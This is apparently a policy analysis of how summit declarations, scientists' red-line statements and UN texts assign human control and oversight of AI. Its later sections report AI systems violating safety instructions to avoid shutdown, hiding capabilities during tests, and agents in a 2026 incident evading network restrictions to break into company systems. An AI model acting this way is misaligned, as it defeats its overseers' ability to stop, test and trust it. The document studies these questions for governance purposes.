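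The commitment "to protect and promote democratic values" in the leaders' Declaration cannot explain why China was missing from the leaders' session, because the hosts had drawn up the guest list before the leaders adopted the text. The phrase also does not appear in the Ministerial Statement, the only one of the governments' texts that China was in a position to sign.

The choice of guests may instead have made the phrase easy to include. At Bletchley, Britain had already left China off its list of "like-minded" participants for the second day, although The Japan Times (2023) reported that China said it had attended a ministerial meeting that day. The Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada interprets "like-minded" as meaning democracies. When the group widened at Seoul to include Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, which are monarchies, the ministers wrote of "shared values" and human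 rights instead. This pattern suggests that the drafters fitted the wording to the signatories, but no drafting record or statement by a delegation confirms it.

The phrase "democratic values" mainly concerns the goals AI should serve, rather than who should control it. Arguably, a controller who respects those values must answer to the public, but elected governments disagree about whether a company or a ministry should make the final decisions about a model.

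### The risk thresholds

The ministers also planned to identify the thresholds at which a model's risks would be "severe" without suitable safeguards. This could have made their statements on oversight more concrete, because governments would have had to specify how much ability to deceive supervisors or replicate itself was too much for a model to have.

The ministers had only "the ambition of developing proposals for consideration" before the summit in France, but accounts of the plan made it sound firmer. Bhatti told parliament that countries had "agreed to set thresholds", and Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* reported in its headline that they would "set red lines on AI risk".

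Even an agreed threshold would not have stopped a model, because the ministers attached no consequence to crossing it. They were looking for the point at which a risk becomes severe, whereas the companies had promised to define the point at which it becomes intolerable and had attached a consequence to crossing that. When Bryant asked what legal force the shared thresholds would have in Britain, Bhatti's answer did not specify any. The governments' work could still have mattered indirectly, because the companies had agreed that their own thresholds should take account of their home governments' views and align with international agreements those governments had joined.

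The governments do not appear to have published shared thresholds before the Paris summit in February 2025. French officials had already told CSIS, the Washington think tank that published *The AI Seoul Summit*, that safety would be only one of five topics in Paris, which left less room for work on the thresholds. Companies that had published frameworks by then had to set their own thresholds without a common government standard.

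## The statements of the International Dialogues on AI Safety

Two weeks before the Bletchley summit, a group of Chinese and Western scientists agreed on a joint statement at the first of the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series that has produced five statements so far. They asked for "human control" and, like the governments in the summit texts, did not specify whose. But they gave regulators and governments more definite jobs than the summit texts do, and were more specific about who should be able to refuse permission for a model or shut it down.

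### Who convenes and who signs

Four computer scientists convened the first Dialogue: Yoshua Bengio of Montreal, Stuart Russell of Berkeley, and Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University in Beijing. According to ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), they met at Ditchley Park, near Oxford, on 18–20 October 2023. FAR.AI, an AI safety research non-profit, organised the event with Russell's research centre and the Ditchley Foundation, according to *Leading Scientists Call for Global Action at International Dialogue on AI Safety* (2023).

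The Safe AI Forum, which began as a project of FAR.AI, now runs the series. The organisers' page, *International Dialogues on AI Safety*, says that the forum takes no money from corporate AI labs, but the page does not name the forum's donors. Partners for individual meetings have included the Berggruen Institute, an American think tank, and two state-backed Chinese bodies, the Beijing Academy of AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory.

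Some of the signatories work for AI companies or governments. International Dialogues on AI Safety's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* lists the chief executive of Zhipu AI and ByteDance's head of research as signatories of the Beijing statement, and an Anthropic researcher as a signatory of the Venice and Shanghai statements. An official of Singapore's media and technology regulator signed the Venice statement, and two staff members of a research academy under China's industry ministry signed the Shanghai statement.

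The signatories are individuals, listed with their posts, and no company or ministry signs. Chinese and American professors can therefore agree on a red line without committing their governments or employers to anything. Zhipu's chief executive signed the Beijing statement in March 2024, and the company joined the Seoul commitments in May, but it had published no safety framework when METR compiled its list.

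Diplomats call unofficial talks of this kind track II diplomacy. *International AI safety dialogues* (Guest, Aird and Heide, 2023) draws on research about track II diplomacy to advise organisers. Fynn Heide later co-founded the Safe AI Forum. Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* compares the Dialogues to the scientists' campaign against nuclear weapons in the 1950s. That campaign began with the Russell–Einstein manifesto of 1955, whose signatories wrote that they were speaking "not as members of this or that nation, continent, or creed".

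### Ditchley, 2023

The Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023) gives the first statement in English and Chinese. Its 19 signatories warn that future systems "may escape human control altogether" and later write, "Sufficient human control needs to be ensured for these systems." That sentence leaves out who should ensure the control and who should have it.

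The scientists were more specific about intent than the governments at Bletchley, who referred only to "human intent". They wanted systems "demonstrably aligned with their designer's intent, as well as appropriate norms and values". This puts the designer first, but the statement has no rule for cases where the designer's intent conflicts with other people's norms. The signatories did recognize the danger, adding that "even aligned AI systems could destabilize or disempower existing institutions". For example, if one company's aligned models did most of a country's legal work, the courts could lose much of their influence even though every model remained under human control.

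They also recommended red lines that, if crossed, would "mandate immediate termination of an AI system", including all its copies, and asked governments to work together to create and preserve the ability to do this. A government could keep the ability to shut systems down itself or require every developer to have it. Two weeks later, participants in the Bletchley session chaired by Zeng Yi, one of the signatories, noted that terminating all copies may be impossible for a model that anyone can download.

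The scientists also wanted developers to show, "to regulators' satisfaction", that their systems would not cross the red lines. For the most advanced systems, developers would have to do this during training as well as before deployment. Russell said that developers who fail to demonstrate safety "cannot build or deploy their systems. Full stop." On his reading, regulators have a veto, which none of the governments' texts from Bletchley or Seoul gives them.

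### The Beijing red lines, 2024

The second International Dialogue on AI Safety, held on 10 and 11 March 2024, produced the *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which lists five red lines: autonomous replication or improvement, power seeking, help with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and deception.

The first rule prohibits any system "able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance". It also covers the creation of new systems with similar or greater abilities. The word "able" makes this a limit on what a system can do, so a model that could copy itself unaided would break the rule even if it never tried. Its developer would have to build it so that copying fails unless a person takes part.

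Two months later in Seoul, ministers described a similar danger as replication "without explicit human approval or permission". The scientists' statement is stricter because it also requires human assistance. In the earlier example, a customer approves an AI agent's plan to start fifty copies of itself. If the agent then rents the servers and copies itself without further help, she has approved but not assisted, so the agent has crossed the Beijing line. If she types in a password for the servers, she has arguably assisted too. Neither text requires her to have authority over the model.

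The same difficulty affects self-improvement. Suppose a model designs its own successor, and an engineer reads a summary of the design and starts the training run. She has approved and assisted the work, but she may not have understood it. Her employer makes the decision and does not have to tell a regulator. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025), which discusses this red line, acknowledges that "the criteria for meaningful human approval remain unclear".

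The red line on deception identifies the people involved more precisely. No system should be able to consistently mislead "its designers or regulators" about whether it might cross the other lines. Misleading regulators alone would breach this line, so it covers a developer who trains a model to fool a government's tests. The Seoul ministers' wording left that case unclear.

The red line on power seeking prohibits an AI system from acting to "unduly increase its power and influence". This covers the system's own power, not its owner's, so a politician who used a perfectly obedient model to entrench himself in office would not obviously cross it.

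For enforcement, the scientists wanted governments to register advanced models and to have "levers to stem distribution and operation of dangerous models". Developers would have to show that red lines would not be crossed. An international audit would determine whether each country's rules met global standards, and a country that failed the audit could lose access to global markets.

### Venice, 2024

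The third Dialogue, in September 2024, concentrated on enforcing the Beijing red lines, according to *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks*. International Dialogues on AI Safety's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) warns of "loss of human control", again without specifying which humans, but is more exact about procedure. It says developers "must demonstrate to domestic authorities" that their systems will not cross red lines. Before deploying the more capable models, they must also submit a safety case, a quantitative analysis meant to convince the scientific community that the design is safe.

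The Venice statement also says that states "could require that independent experts approve a developer's safety case" before the developer trains or deploys a model further. The experts could then veto the work, but only where a state had given them that power. The scientists don't specify who would choose the experts.

Some of the proposed control would be automatic. The signatories want checks that run alongside a model and shut it down if somebody uses it outside the conditions for which its developer argued it was safe. Whoever set those conditions, presumably the developer with the regulator's agreement, would therefore have decided in advance when the model should be stopped.

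An international body would bring national authorities together and ensure that states adopt minimum measures, such as model registration and "tripwires". Over time it could set standards for verifying that states enforce their own rules. The body would therefore check states, which would check companies, and the signatories do not give it the power to stop a model.

### Shanghai, 2025, and London, 2026

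The fourth Dialogue met in Shanghai from 22 to 25 July 2025 and focused on AI systems that deceive people. *International Dialogues on AI Safety* summarises the scientists' aim as ensuring that advanced systems "remain controllable and aligned with human intentions and values". "Controllable" means that somebody could control the system, but does not specify who. "Human intentions" is broader than the designer's intent mentioned at Ditchley, and does not establish whose intentions should prevail when two groups want different things.

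The organisers also quote a more specific sentence from the statement, which warns that some systems already show "the capability and propensity to undermine their creators' safety and control efforts". Here, the developers' control is at risk. According to the organisers, the statement also recommends that developers be required to provide safety assurance and that an international body coordinate the standards and verification for global red lines.

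Yicai Global's *AI’s Rapid Rise Demands Urgent Global Control, Chinese Turing Laureate Says* described the Shanghai statement as the first global call for governments and researchers to keep AI under human control. This somewhat overstates its novelty, since the Ditchley signatories had asked for "sufficient human control" in 2023, although their sentence was not addressed to anyone.

The London Dialogue, which Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤* (2026) dates to 17–19 April 2026, shifted the focus to people who use AI to attack others. Tsinghua IIIS's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) reports a warning that non-state actors with little technical skill would gain some state-level cyberattack capabilities within a year. The declaration calls for states to coordinate prevention, and its priorities include stronger safeguards on frontier models.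 The same summary lists loss of control over autonomous systems among the broader challenges ahead.

The London signatories want to prevent criminals from directing models to attack power stations. A model used this way would still be under human control in the plainest sense, so the signatories cannot accept control by just any human.

### Who could stop a model

The table applies the five questions to the main phrases. The Shanghai entry uses the organisers' summary.

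| Wording | Who controls? | Over what? | By what means? | For whose ends? | Answerable to whom? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Sufficient human control" (Ditchley) | Not stated | Advanced AI systems | Not stated | The designer's, within "appropriate norms and values" | Not stated |
| "immediate termination" (Ditchley) | Governments, which preserve the capacity | Systems that cross a red line, and all copies | "rapid and safe shut-down procedures" | Humanity's, in avoiding unacceptable risks | Not stated |
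| "explicit human approval and assistance" (Beijing) | Any human | Systems that copy or improve themselves | Approval and practical help | Not stated | Not stated |
| "levers to stem distribution and operation" (Beijing) | Governments | Dangerous models | Registration and unspecified levers | Not stated | An international audit of national rules |
| "independent experts approve" (Venice) | Experts, if a state requires it | Models above a warning threshold | Approval before further training or deployment | Not stated | Not stated |
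| "controllable and aligned with human intentions and values" (Shanghai) | Not stated | Advanced AI systems | Not stated | Humans in general | Not stated |

The scientists don't name a controller in the phrases that contain the word "human". They name one only where they write about termination, levers and approval, and it is usually a government or somebody a government has authorised.

This goes beyond checking, because a regulator who can refuse a model can prevent its use, and a government that can terminate every copy can stop it. In the earlier dispute between a company and a government, officials could cite the Beijing statement to support their order, since it gives governments powers over dangerous models. The company could reply that its model crosses no red line, because the one on cyberattacks covers only attacks that a system carries out autonomously, and this model only helps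 people break in. The scientists did not specify who decides whether a model that crosses no red line is dangerous.

The statements also divide control by subject. Governments would decide whether a model is too dangerous to exist or operate, while the developer would still make all other decisions about it. For example, a company could change which political arguments its model presents to millions of users, and the red lines would give a regulator no authority to intervene.

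The arrangement is weaker between countries. If one state approves a model that others consider unsafe, the others can close their markets to its products. That would hurt a company that sells abroad, but it would have little effect on a company that uses the model only in its own laboratory, or on a government that wants the model for its own use.

### The Chinese versions

The Chinese texts differ from the English on several of these points. The Venice comparisons below use Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤* (2024), which prints both versions.

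| Statement | English | Chinese, translated literally |
|---|---|---|
| Ditchley | "Sufficient human control needs to be ensured" | "We must ensure that these systems have sufficient human control" |
| Ditchley | Developers "should demonstrate to regulators' satisfaction" | Developers "must prove to regulators", in order "to obtain the regulators' approval" |
| Ditchley | "appropriate norms and values" | "social norms and values" |
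| Venice | "Loss of human control" | "Loss of control" (失控) |
| Venice | Methods that states can have "mutually enforced" | Methods whose use states can "mutually supervise" |

The second difference matters most, because the Chinese text states the veto that an English reader has to infer from "satisfaction" and uses "must" where the English has "should". Russell's remark shows that at least one English-speaking signatory understood the sentence the same way. The first difference gives the job of ensuring control to "we", but that could mean the signatories or all of humanity, and neither is in a position to switch off a model.

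The Chinese translation of the Venice warning omits the word "human" because 失控 is an ordinary Chinese term for something going out of control. The omission doesn't suggest that the Chinese signatories wanted anyone other than humans in charge. Elsewhere the translation adds a reference to control, in a sentence about being ready "when we need to control advanced AI". The corresponding English sentence is only a call for techniques to be ready before advanced AI arrives.

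Gu's (2025) report for the Chinese news site Huanqiu, *“AI教父”辛顿, 姚期智等科学家*, describes the aim of the Shanghai statement as ensuring that AI systems are "under human control" (受人类掌控) and conform to human values. This demands more than the organisers' English word, "controllable", because it requires someone to be in control already. Gu also leaves out human intentions. But Gu's wording and the organisers' English are both summaries, so the differences may come from the people who wrote them.

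The differences between the Chinese and English texts do not appear to conceal a disagreement among the drafters. Tsinghua AIR labels the English text of the Venice statement the original and its own Chinese text an official translation. The organisers' site and the Center for Human-Compatible AI also give different Chinese translations of the Ditchley statement's opening sentence, which would be odd if the signatories had negotiated the Chinese word by word.

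### What signatories have said about whose control they mean

Signatories have publicly said more about who must prove that a system is safe than about who should give it orders. At Ditchley, Bengio asked developers to "demonstrate the safety of their approach before training and deploying". In his earlier comment on Bletchley, Ó hÉigeartaigh, who later signed at Shanghai, called for outside oversight of companies. Both comments concern checks on the developer and assume that the developer runs the system.

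Several signatories also co-wrote *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton et al., *Science*, 2024), whose abstract warns of "an irreversible loss of human control over autonomous AI systems". "Human control" here again means control by humans in general. Zeng has partly moved away from the vocabulary of control. His slides *From Safety Redlines to Live in Harmony with AGI* describe a step "From Risk Prevention to Optimizing Symbiosis", which suggests a future relationship with AI in which humans don't simply command it.

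The Venice statement contains one reason the statements stay away from politics. In it, the scientists asked states to "carve out AI safety as a cooperative area", separate from their competition over AI capabilities. A large part of that competition is over whether the US government, the Chinese government or a company should command the most capable models, so a statement that took a position on this would have undone the separation.

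The intended audience probably mattered too. After the Beijing Dialogue, the scientists presented their red lines to senior Chinese officials, who "expressed enthusiasm", according to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024). The officials would presumably have been less receptive to a demand that those who control AI answer to voters. The signatories also had reason to limit their red lines to physical and technical dangers. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) explains that Chinese regulators' standards for approving chatbots cover political content, and that a question about Uyghur cultural preservation can count as "undermining national unity". With the red lines limited in this way, Western signatories could accept a regulator's veto over models that copy themselves without also accepting one over political content.

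There is also a less political explanation. DailyAI's *Western, Chinese scientists draw AI development ‘red lines’* quotes Bengio as saying in Beijing that "Science doesn't know how to make sure" future systems are safe. If nobody yet knows how to control such a system, researchers may reasonably start with whether control is possible at all. Bengio called for "both scientific and political solutions" in the same remarks, so he did not think the science would be enough.

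### The Global Call for AI Red Lines

A much larger group took up the idea of red lines in September 2025, in an appeal launched during the UN General Assembly. According to the campaign's page, *Appel mondial à établir des lignes rouges pour l’IA*, more than 300 prominent figures and 90 organisations support it. The supporters include 11 former heads of state and ministers.

The English text, *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, uses the phrase "meaningful human control", which does not appear in the Dialogues' published statements from Ditchley, Beijing and Venice. The signatories use it in a warning rather than a demand, writing that many experts expect that it "will become increasingly difficult to exert meaningful human control in the coming years". Like the Seoul ministers who wrote of "meaningful human oversight", they do not specify which humans they mean or what would make the control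 meaningful.

The demand is for governments to agree on international red lines. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, describes these as prohibitions on "specific unacceptable uses and behaviours of AI systems". A ban on a behaviour, such as a system copying itself, limits the machine, while a ban on a use limits the person controlling the system, even if it does exactly what that person wants.

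## Human oversight in United Nations resolutions and reports

The UN General Assembly had adopted four texts on civilian AI by September 2025, when campaigners launched their appeal for red lines there. Three refer to human oversight, but none contains a commitment to human control. The UN has separate texts on autonomous weapons.

| Text | Date | Who led | Adoption | Human oversight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
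| Resolution 78/265 | 21 March 2024 | United States | Without a vote | One clause, with examples |
| Resolution 78/311 | 1 July 2024 | China | Without a vote | Apparently none |
| Global Digital Compact | 22 September 2024 | Sweden and Zambia, as facilitators | Without a vote, after a vote on procedure | A general aim and a commitment on AI |
| Resolution 79/325 | 26 August 2025 | Costa Rica and Spain, as facilitators | Without a vote | A topic for discussion |

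### The American resolution

The draft of United Nations resolution 78/265, *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems*, lists 55 sponsoring countries. China is not among them but joined as a sponsor before the resolution was adopted. By then, more than 120 other states backed the United States' text, according to UN DESA's *General Assembly adopts landmark resolution on artificial intelligence*.

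Linda Thomas-Greenfield, the American ambassador, said afterwards that the members had "chosen to govern artificial intelligence rather than let it govern us". Her "us" refers to people as opposed to machines, so her statement does not help resolve the earlier dispute between the company and the government.

Among many other measures in the resolution, the Assembly encourages states to promote "human oversight" of AI systems that make or support decisions affecting their users. Its examples are "review of automated decisions", the option of having a human decide instead, and redress for people whom such decisions harm. States are to do this where appropriate and in line with their own priorities.

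Suppose a city uses software to decide applications for housing benefit, and the software refuses a woman who is entitled to it. Under the first example, a person would review her case. This specifies what the person does and what they review, unlike the Bletchley phrase "appropriate human oversight" or the Seoul phrase "meaningful human oversight". It also implies that the reviewer has some power to change the result, because the review would otherwise be of little use to her.

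The clause still doesn't identify the reviewer, who could be a city official, an employee of the firm that sold the software, an ombudsman or a judge. These people have different interests. The firm's employee might hesitate to record that the product failed, and the official might be under pressure to keep spending down.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since 2018, gives people subject to certain automated decisions a right to human intervention "on the part of the controller", meaning the organisation that decides why and how to process personal data. If a city made such a decision about someone, that person would know that the city has to provide the reviewer, although the city could still choose which employee to assign. The General Assembly's clause is less exact than this earlier model because it has no equivalent of "on the part of the controller".

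Reviewing decisions also does little about the dangers raised at the summits and by the scientists. When a model copies itself onto rented servers, no one has been refused anything, and no one affected may know enough to complain. The UN wording that comes closest to naming a person therefore covers everyday administrative decisions much better than loss of control.

The Assembly also calls on states and, where applicable, other stakeholders "to refrain from or cease the use" of systems that cannot operate in compliance with international human rights law, as IISD's *UNGA steers use of safe, secure, trustworthy AI for sustainable development* reports. A police force might have to stop using a facial recognition system under this clause, but that would not give it control over the system, since the supplier could go on selling the same software to others.

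Government officials in the dispute with the company could cite the clause only if they showed that the model fails this test. The company would reply that most of its customers use the model lawfully. The Assembly did not specify who should judge whether a model fails the test.

### The Chinese resolution

Three months later, the Assembly adopted resolution 78/311, *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (2024), without a vote. More than 140 states sponsored it, and the United States supported it. According to ABC News' *UN adopts Chinese resolution with US support on closing the gap*, China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called the American resolution "more general" and described China's as focused on capacity-building, which means helping poorer countries acquire the skills and equipment for AI.

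The China-proposed General Assembly resolution on AI capacity-building appears to have no clause on human control or oversight. Its closest principle is that AI should be "human-centered", which Xinhua's *UNGA adopts China-proposed resolution to enhance int'l cooperation on AI capacity-building* (2024) quotes alongside the aim of benefiting humanity. Both describe whose interests AI should serve, so a company, ministry or international agency could claim to be human-centered while keeping every decision for itself.

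The resolution's subject still matters for control, because a government without engineers or computing power can pass a law about a foreign model but may struggle to find out whether the model breaks it. Capacity is therefore one of the means of control, and states compete over it. Fu thanked the United States for its role in the negotiations and, in the same report, criticised an American plan to restrict investment in Chinese AI.

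### The Global Digital Compact

World leaders adopted the Global Digital Compact at the Summit of the Future in New York, as an annex to a broader agreement, the Pact for the Future. In it they recognise the need "to ensure human oversight of technology" in ways that advance sustainable development and human rights. This wording covers technology in general, which would include phone networks and payment systems. The sentence states the purpose of oversight more clearly than most of the summit texts do, but it doesn't specify who should carry it out or how.

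In the part about AI, governments commit to promoting transparency, accountability and "robust human oversight" of AI systems in compliance with international law. "Robust" suggests oversight that continues to work under pressure, for example when a company is rushing to release a product. Like "appropriate" and "meaningful" in the summit texts, it describes the quality of the oversight but not who provides it.

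UNESCO's member states had been more demanding in their 2021 recommendation on AI ethics. They agreed that it should always be possible to attribute responsibility for an AI system to a person or an existing legal entity. A state following the recommendation would have to identify who is responsible, but that person or entity would not necessarily be able to stop the system.

Before the Assembly adopted the Pact, Russia proposed an amendment, unrelated to AI, declaring that the UN should not intervene in matters essentially within a state's domestic jurisdiction. The Republic of the Congo, speaking for African states, moved that the Assembly take no action on the amendment. The motion passed by 143 votes to 7, with 15 abstentions, and the Assembly then adopted the Pact and its annexes, including the Compact, without a vote. Russia's objection concerned the limits of UN authority within states,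 which would matter a great deal if anyone proposed that an international body exercise human control over AI, but the passages on human oversight do not raise that possibility.

### Resolution 79/325

Resolution 79/325 created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, as the Compact had promised. The Assembly appoints the panel's 40 experts, who serve in a personal capacity. The panel's reports are meant to be relevant to policy but not to prescribe it. The Dialogue is a meeting of governments and other interested groups. The resolution lists human oversight among the Dialogue's topics, in nearly the same words as the Compact.

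Neither body can inspect a model or order a company to do anything. The Assembly made human oversight a commitment in 2024 and an item for discussion in 2025, which is a sensible step if states don't yet know what the commitment requires.

The agreement ended in February 2026, when the Assembly appointed the panel's members by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and the American delegation objected that the panel exceeded the UN's proper role. The United States had led the first of the four resolutions, so it was presumably objecting to the institution more than to the idea of humans overseeing AI.

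The table applies the five questions to the main phrases of the first three texts. It leaves out resolution 79/325, whose wording on oversight is nearly the same as the Compact's.

| Wording | Who controls? | Over what? | By what means? | For whose ends? | Answerable to whom? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "review of automated decisions" (78/265) | A reviewer, not identified | Automated decisions | Review, a human alternative, redress | Not stated | People harmed, through redress |
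| "refrain from or cease the use" (78/265) | States and other stakeholders | Systems that cannot comply with human rights law | Ending their own use | People whose rights are at risk | Not stated |
| "human-centered" (78/311) | Not stated | The development of AI | Not stated | Humanity's | Not stated |
| "human oversight of technology" (Compact) | Humans in general | Technology | Not stated | Sustainable development and human rights | Not stated |
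| "robust human oversight" (Compact) | Humans in general | AI systems | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |

### Oversight in other languages

The UN issues resolutions in six official languages, and a government official in Dakar or Moscow may read only the French or Russian version. How "oversight" is translated could therefore change what states believe they have accepted.

The difficulty is clearest in French, where *contrôle* often means checking. A *contrôle fiscal* is a tax audit, and a *contrôle des billets* is a ticket inspection. But the word can also mean the ability to steer, as when a driver loses *le contrôle* of a car. Its meanings span most of the range from oversight to control, as Manheim and Homewood define those terms. Russian *контроль* has a similar range.

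Translators have not settled on one French equivalent of "oversight". The EU's AI Act requires "human oversight" of high-risk systems, which is *contrôle humain* in the French text. The French text of UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics uses *surveillance* for "oversight". The AI Act's Spanish and German texts use *supervisión humana* and *menschliche Aufsicht*, both of which are closer in meaning to watching than to commanding.

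The translator's choice of noun matters less when the text also describes what the overseer does. The AI Act lists what the overseer must be able to do, including interrupting the system, so the duty is the same in French and English. The examples in resolution 78/265 have a similar effect, because reviewing a decision means checking something a machine has already done, whichever noun the translator uses.

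The Compact's general sentence has no such list. A French reader could reasonably take *contrôle* there to mean that humans must keep the power to direct technology, and *surveillance* to mean that they must monitor it. The same ambiguity would weaken an English commitment to "human control", because the French translation, *contrôle humain*, could mean only inspection. Chinese distinguishes the two ideas more clearly, with 监督 for supervision and 控制 for control, although supervision by a superior body in China often includes the authority to correct.

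Readers of a translation can therefore find a wider range of powers in the text. The translations still don't specify who should exercise those powers, because the French *humain*, Spanish *humana* and Chinese 人类 are as general as "human". No delegation appears to have complained publicly about the translation of these clauses, and diplomats usually negotiate such texts in English.

### The scientific panel's preliminary report

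The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) released its preliminary report on 1 July, a few days before the Dialogue met. The report quotes the Compact's sentence on human oversight in explaining why the panel exists. It represents a broad consensus among the members, who did not have to endorse every point.

The panel writes about control in two senses. The first concerns whether anyone has control over the behaviour of AI systems. The panel finds that reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems are lacking, and that nobody can guarantee scientifically that AI agents will follow instructions. In laboratory tests, some systems have violated their safety instructions to avoid being shut down.

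The other sense of control concerns which group of people has it. The panel compares types of model by the "degree of control" that third parties have, meaning those who use or adapt a model they did not develop.

| Type of model | Third parties' control | Developer's ability to mitigate misuse |
|---|---|---|
| Proprietary | None | Maximum, but currently insufficient |
| Open-weight | Medium | Almost none |
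| Open-source | Medium to high | Almost none |
| Open development | Maximum | Almost none |

Participants at Bletchley noted that nobody can withdraw a model once others have downloaded it. If the hospital in the earlier example had built its appointment system on a copy of an open-weight model, the developer could not have cut off its access, and the government would have had to deal with the hospital directly.

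The panel describes who controls AI at present, which the Assembly's texts do not do. It reports that private companies produced 91% of notable models in 2025, and that many decisions about safeguards, access and release "sit inside private firms". The companies also set their own risk thresholds for restricting a model, without standardised evaluation or outside verification. Government experts mostly see the test results that developers choose to share.

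States differ widely in what they could do about this. The United States has 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters, and China has 15%. In the panel's view, a country that depends on foreign models and infrastructure can end up using AI without "practical control over its standards, safeguards and local fit". People over whom such a country has no influence could fully keep a promise of human control. The panel also warns that concentrated AI capabilities could enable authoritarian capture, a danger that comes from the people who control AI rather than from a loss of human control.

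The panel also notes that a model might hide dangerous capabilities during tests because humans had instructed it to, as well as without being told to. The Seoul ministers left the case of human instruction unclear.

At the launch, Maria Ressa, the Filipino journalist who chairs the panel with Bengio, summed up one finding as "control is not guaranteed". According to an automatic United Nations transcript, a reporter then raised a case in which the US government had withdrawn two of a company's models, Mythos and Fable 5, and had restored them the night before. He asked why the panel had not recommended an international body to examine models before release. Bengio replied that making recommendations was not the panel's role and would politicise its work. Ressa said that prescriptions would come the following week in Geneva, where states would take part.

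### The Geneva Dialogue

The Global Dialogue met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) calls it the first international AI forum to seat all 193 member states alongside companies, researchers and civil society. The last of its four themes combined human rights with "robust human oversight of AI systems".

The question of who should oversee AI was therefore well within the agenda, but Tanner and colleagues report no proposal to give that power to a company, a state or an international body. The American speaker, a White House adviser, emphasised adoption, economic growth and deployment that preserves liberty. The European Commission's representative asked for a credible scientific baseline and warned against a race to the bottom. Both positions have consequences for who controls AI. For example, a government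 that relies mainly on adoption and growth leaves more decisions to companies. Tanner and colleagues do not report either speaker discussing these consequences.

In the more than 1,500 written submissions sent before the meeting, governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first. Most other groups ranked safety first, and human oversight also scored highly. The panel found that most governments cannot assess the most capable models, so many may have thought they needed to build capacity before they could oversee anything.

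Several experts who discussed the meeting later that month thought it had gone reasonably well, and some saw it as the first real opportunity for governments of the Global South to shape the rules. Others found the meeting's discussions abstract. The Dialogue is due to meet again in New York in May 2027, and its current mandate doesn't cover any sessions after that.

### The September brief on loss of control

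The next publication from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI was a brief about an actual failure. Between May and July 2026, AI agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity training and evaluations got around network restrictions and broke into parts of the systems of OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. No human directed the individual steps, according to the panel's summary of the brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*.

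According to the United Nations press release *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the brief counts control as lost when humans "cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop" an AI system that acts autonomously. This resembles the definition in the EU's Code of Practice, which also refers only to humans in general.

Hugging Face's staff never had the power to direct OpenAI's agents, so they could not lose it in the incident. OpenAI's staff did have that power. The agents broke through limits that OpenAI had set, but people eventually stopped them. Whether this counts as loss of control depends on whose inability to control the agents matters, and on whether failing to constrain a system is enough when someone can still stop it. The panel presents the incident as a warning about one possible route to loss of control, and adds that stopping these agents does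 not prove that humans will be able to stop more capable ones.

The panel also refers to different people's intentions. According to Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'*, the brief defines misalignment as conflict with "the user's intentions" and describes the agents' goal as one that "developers had not assigned". The panel's own summary refers to "human intentions". The differences hardly matter in this case, because OpenAI was both the developer and the user. They would matter if a customer asked an agent to break into a rival's network. An agent that refused would be going against the user's intentions but following the developer's, and it would be perverse to call the refusal misalignment.

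In *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) object more broadly that the brief treats a failure of corporate oversight as a technical fault in a model, and so sets aside who built and deployed the system. In their view, the agents did what OpenAI's setup led them to do, since it gave them a fixed goal, removed the legitimate ways of reaching it and left the norms weak. They think existing corporate liability is enough to justify action, without any contested claims about catastrophe.

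Their criticism of the definition has some force, because the definition focuses on what humans in general can do, although one company had chosen the network, the access and the tests. The criticism is less fair to the brief as a whole. The critics themselves quote the panel as tracing the agents' behaviour to "deliberate corporate choices about training, evaluation and deployment". The panel also discusses civil liability as a way to place some of the costs on those responsible, though a company would answer to a court only after the damage had occurred. The panel notes that causation can be hard to prove, reasonable care can be hard to define, and losses can be too large for one firm to pay.

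Assigning liability would also leave open who may intervene while the agents are still running. The panel observes that failures can cross borders and that no single company or country sees enough incidents to recognise every pattern. It suggests that AI safety may no longer be only a matter of corporate governance and could also involve "collective security". In the UN, collective security normally means states acting together against a threat, so the phrase may imply a role for governments that the definition leaves out.

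UN Secretary-General António Guterres went a little further in a statement welcoming both the brief and a call by national leaders for control of frontier models. WAM (2026) reports that he urged states to explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross capability thresholds. Such an institution could convene governments over a dangerous model, but one of those governments would still have to order the company to stop the model.

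## Human control in US and Chinese statements

The United States and China have most of the computing power in the largest known AI clusters, so orders to stop a frontier model would mostly have to come from one of their governments. Chinese leaders speak of human control as a general principle for AI, while American officials have applied the phrase mainly to military decisions.

### The decision to use nuclear weapons

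After Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima in November 2024, the White House announced that they had "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". According to Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes*, the official Chinese summary of the meeting made the same point.

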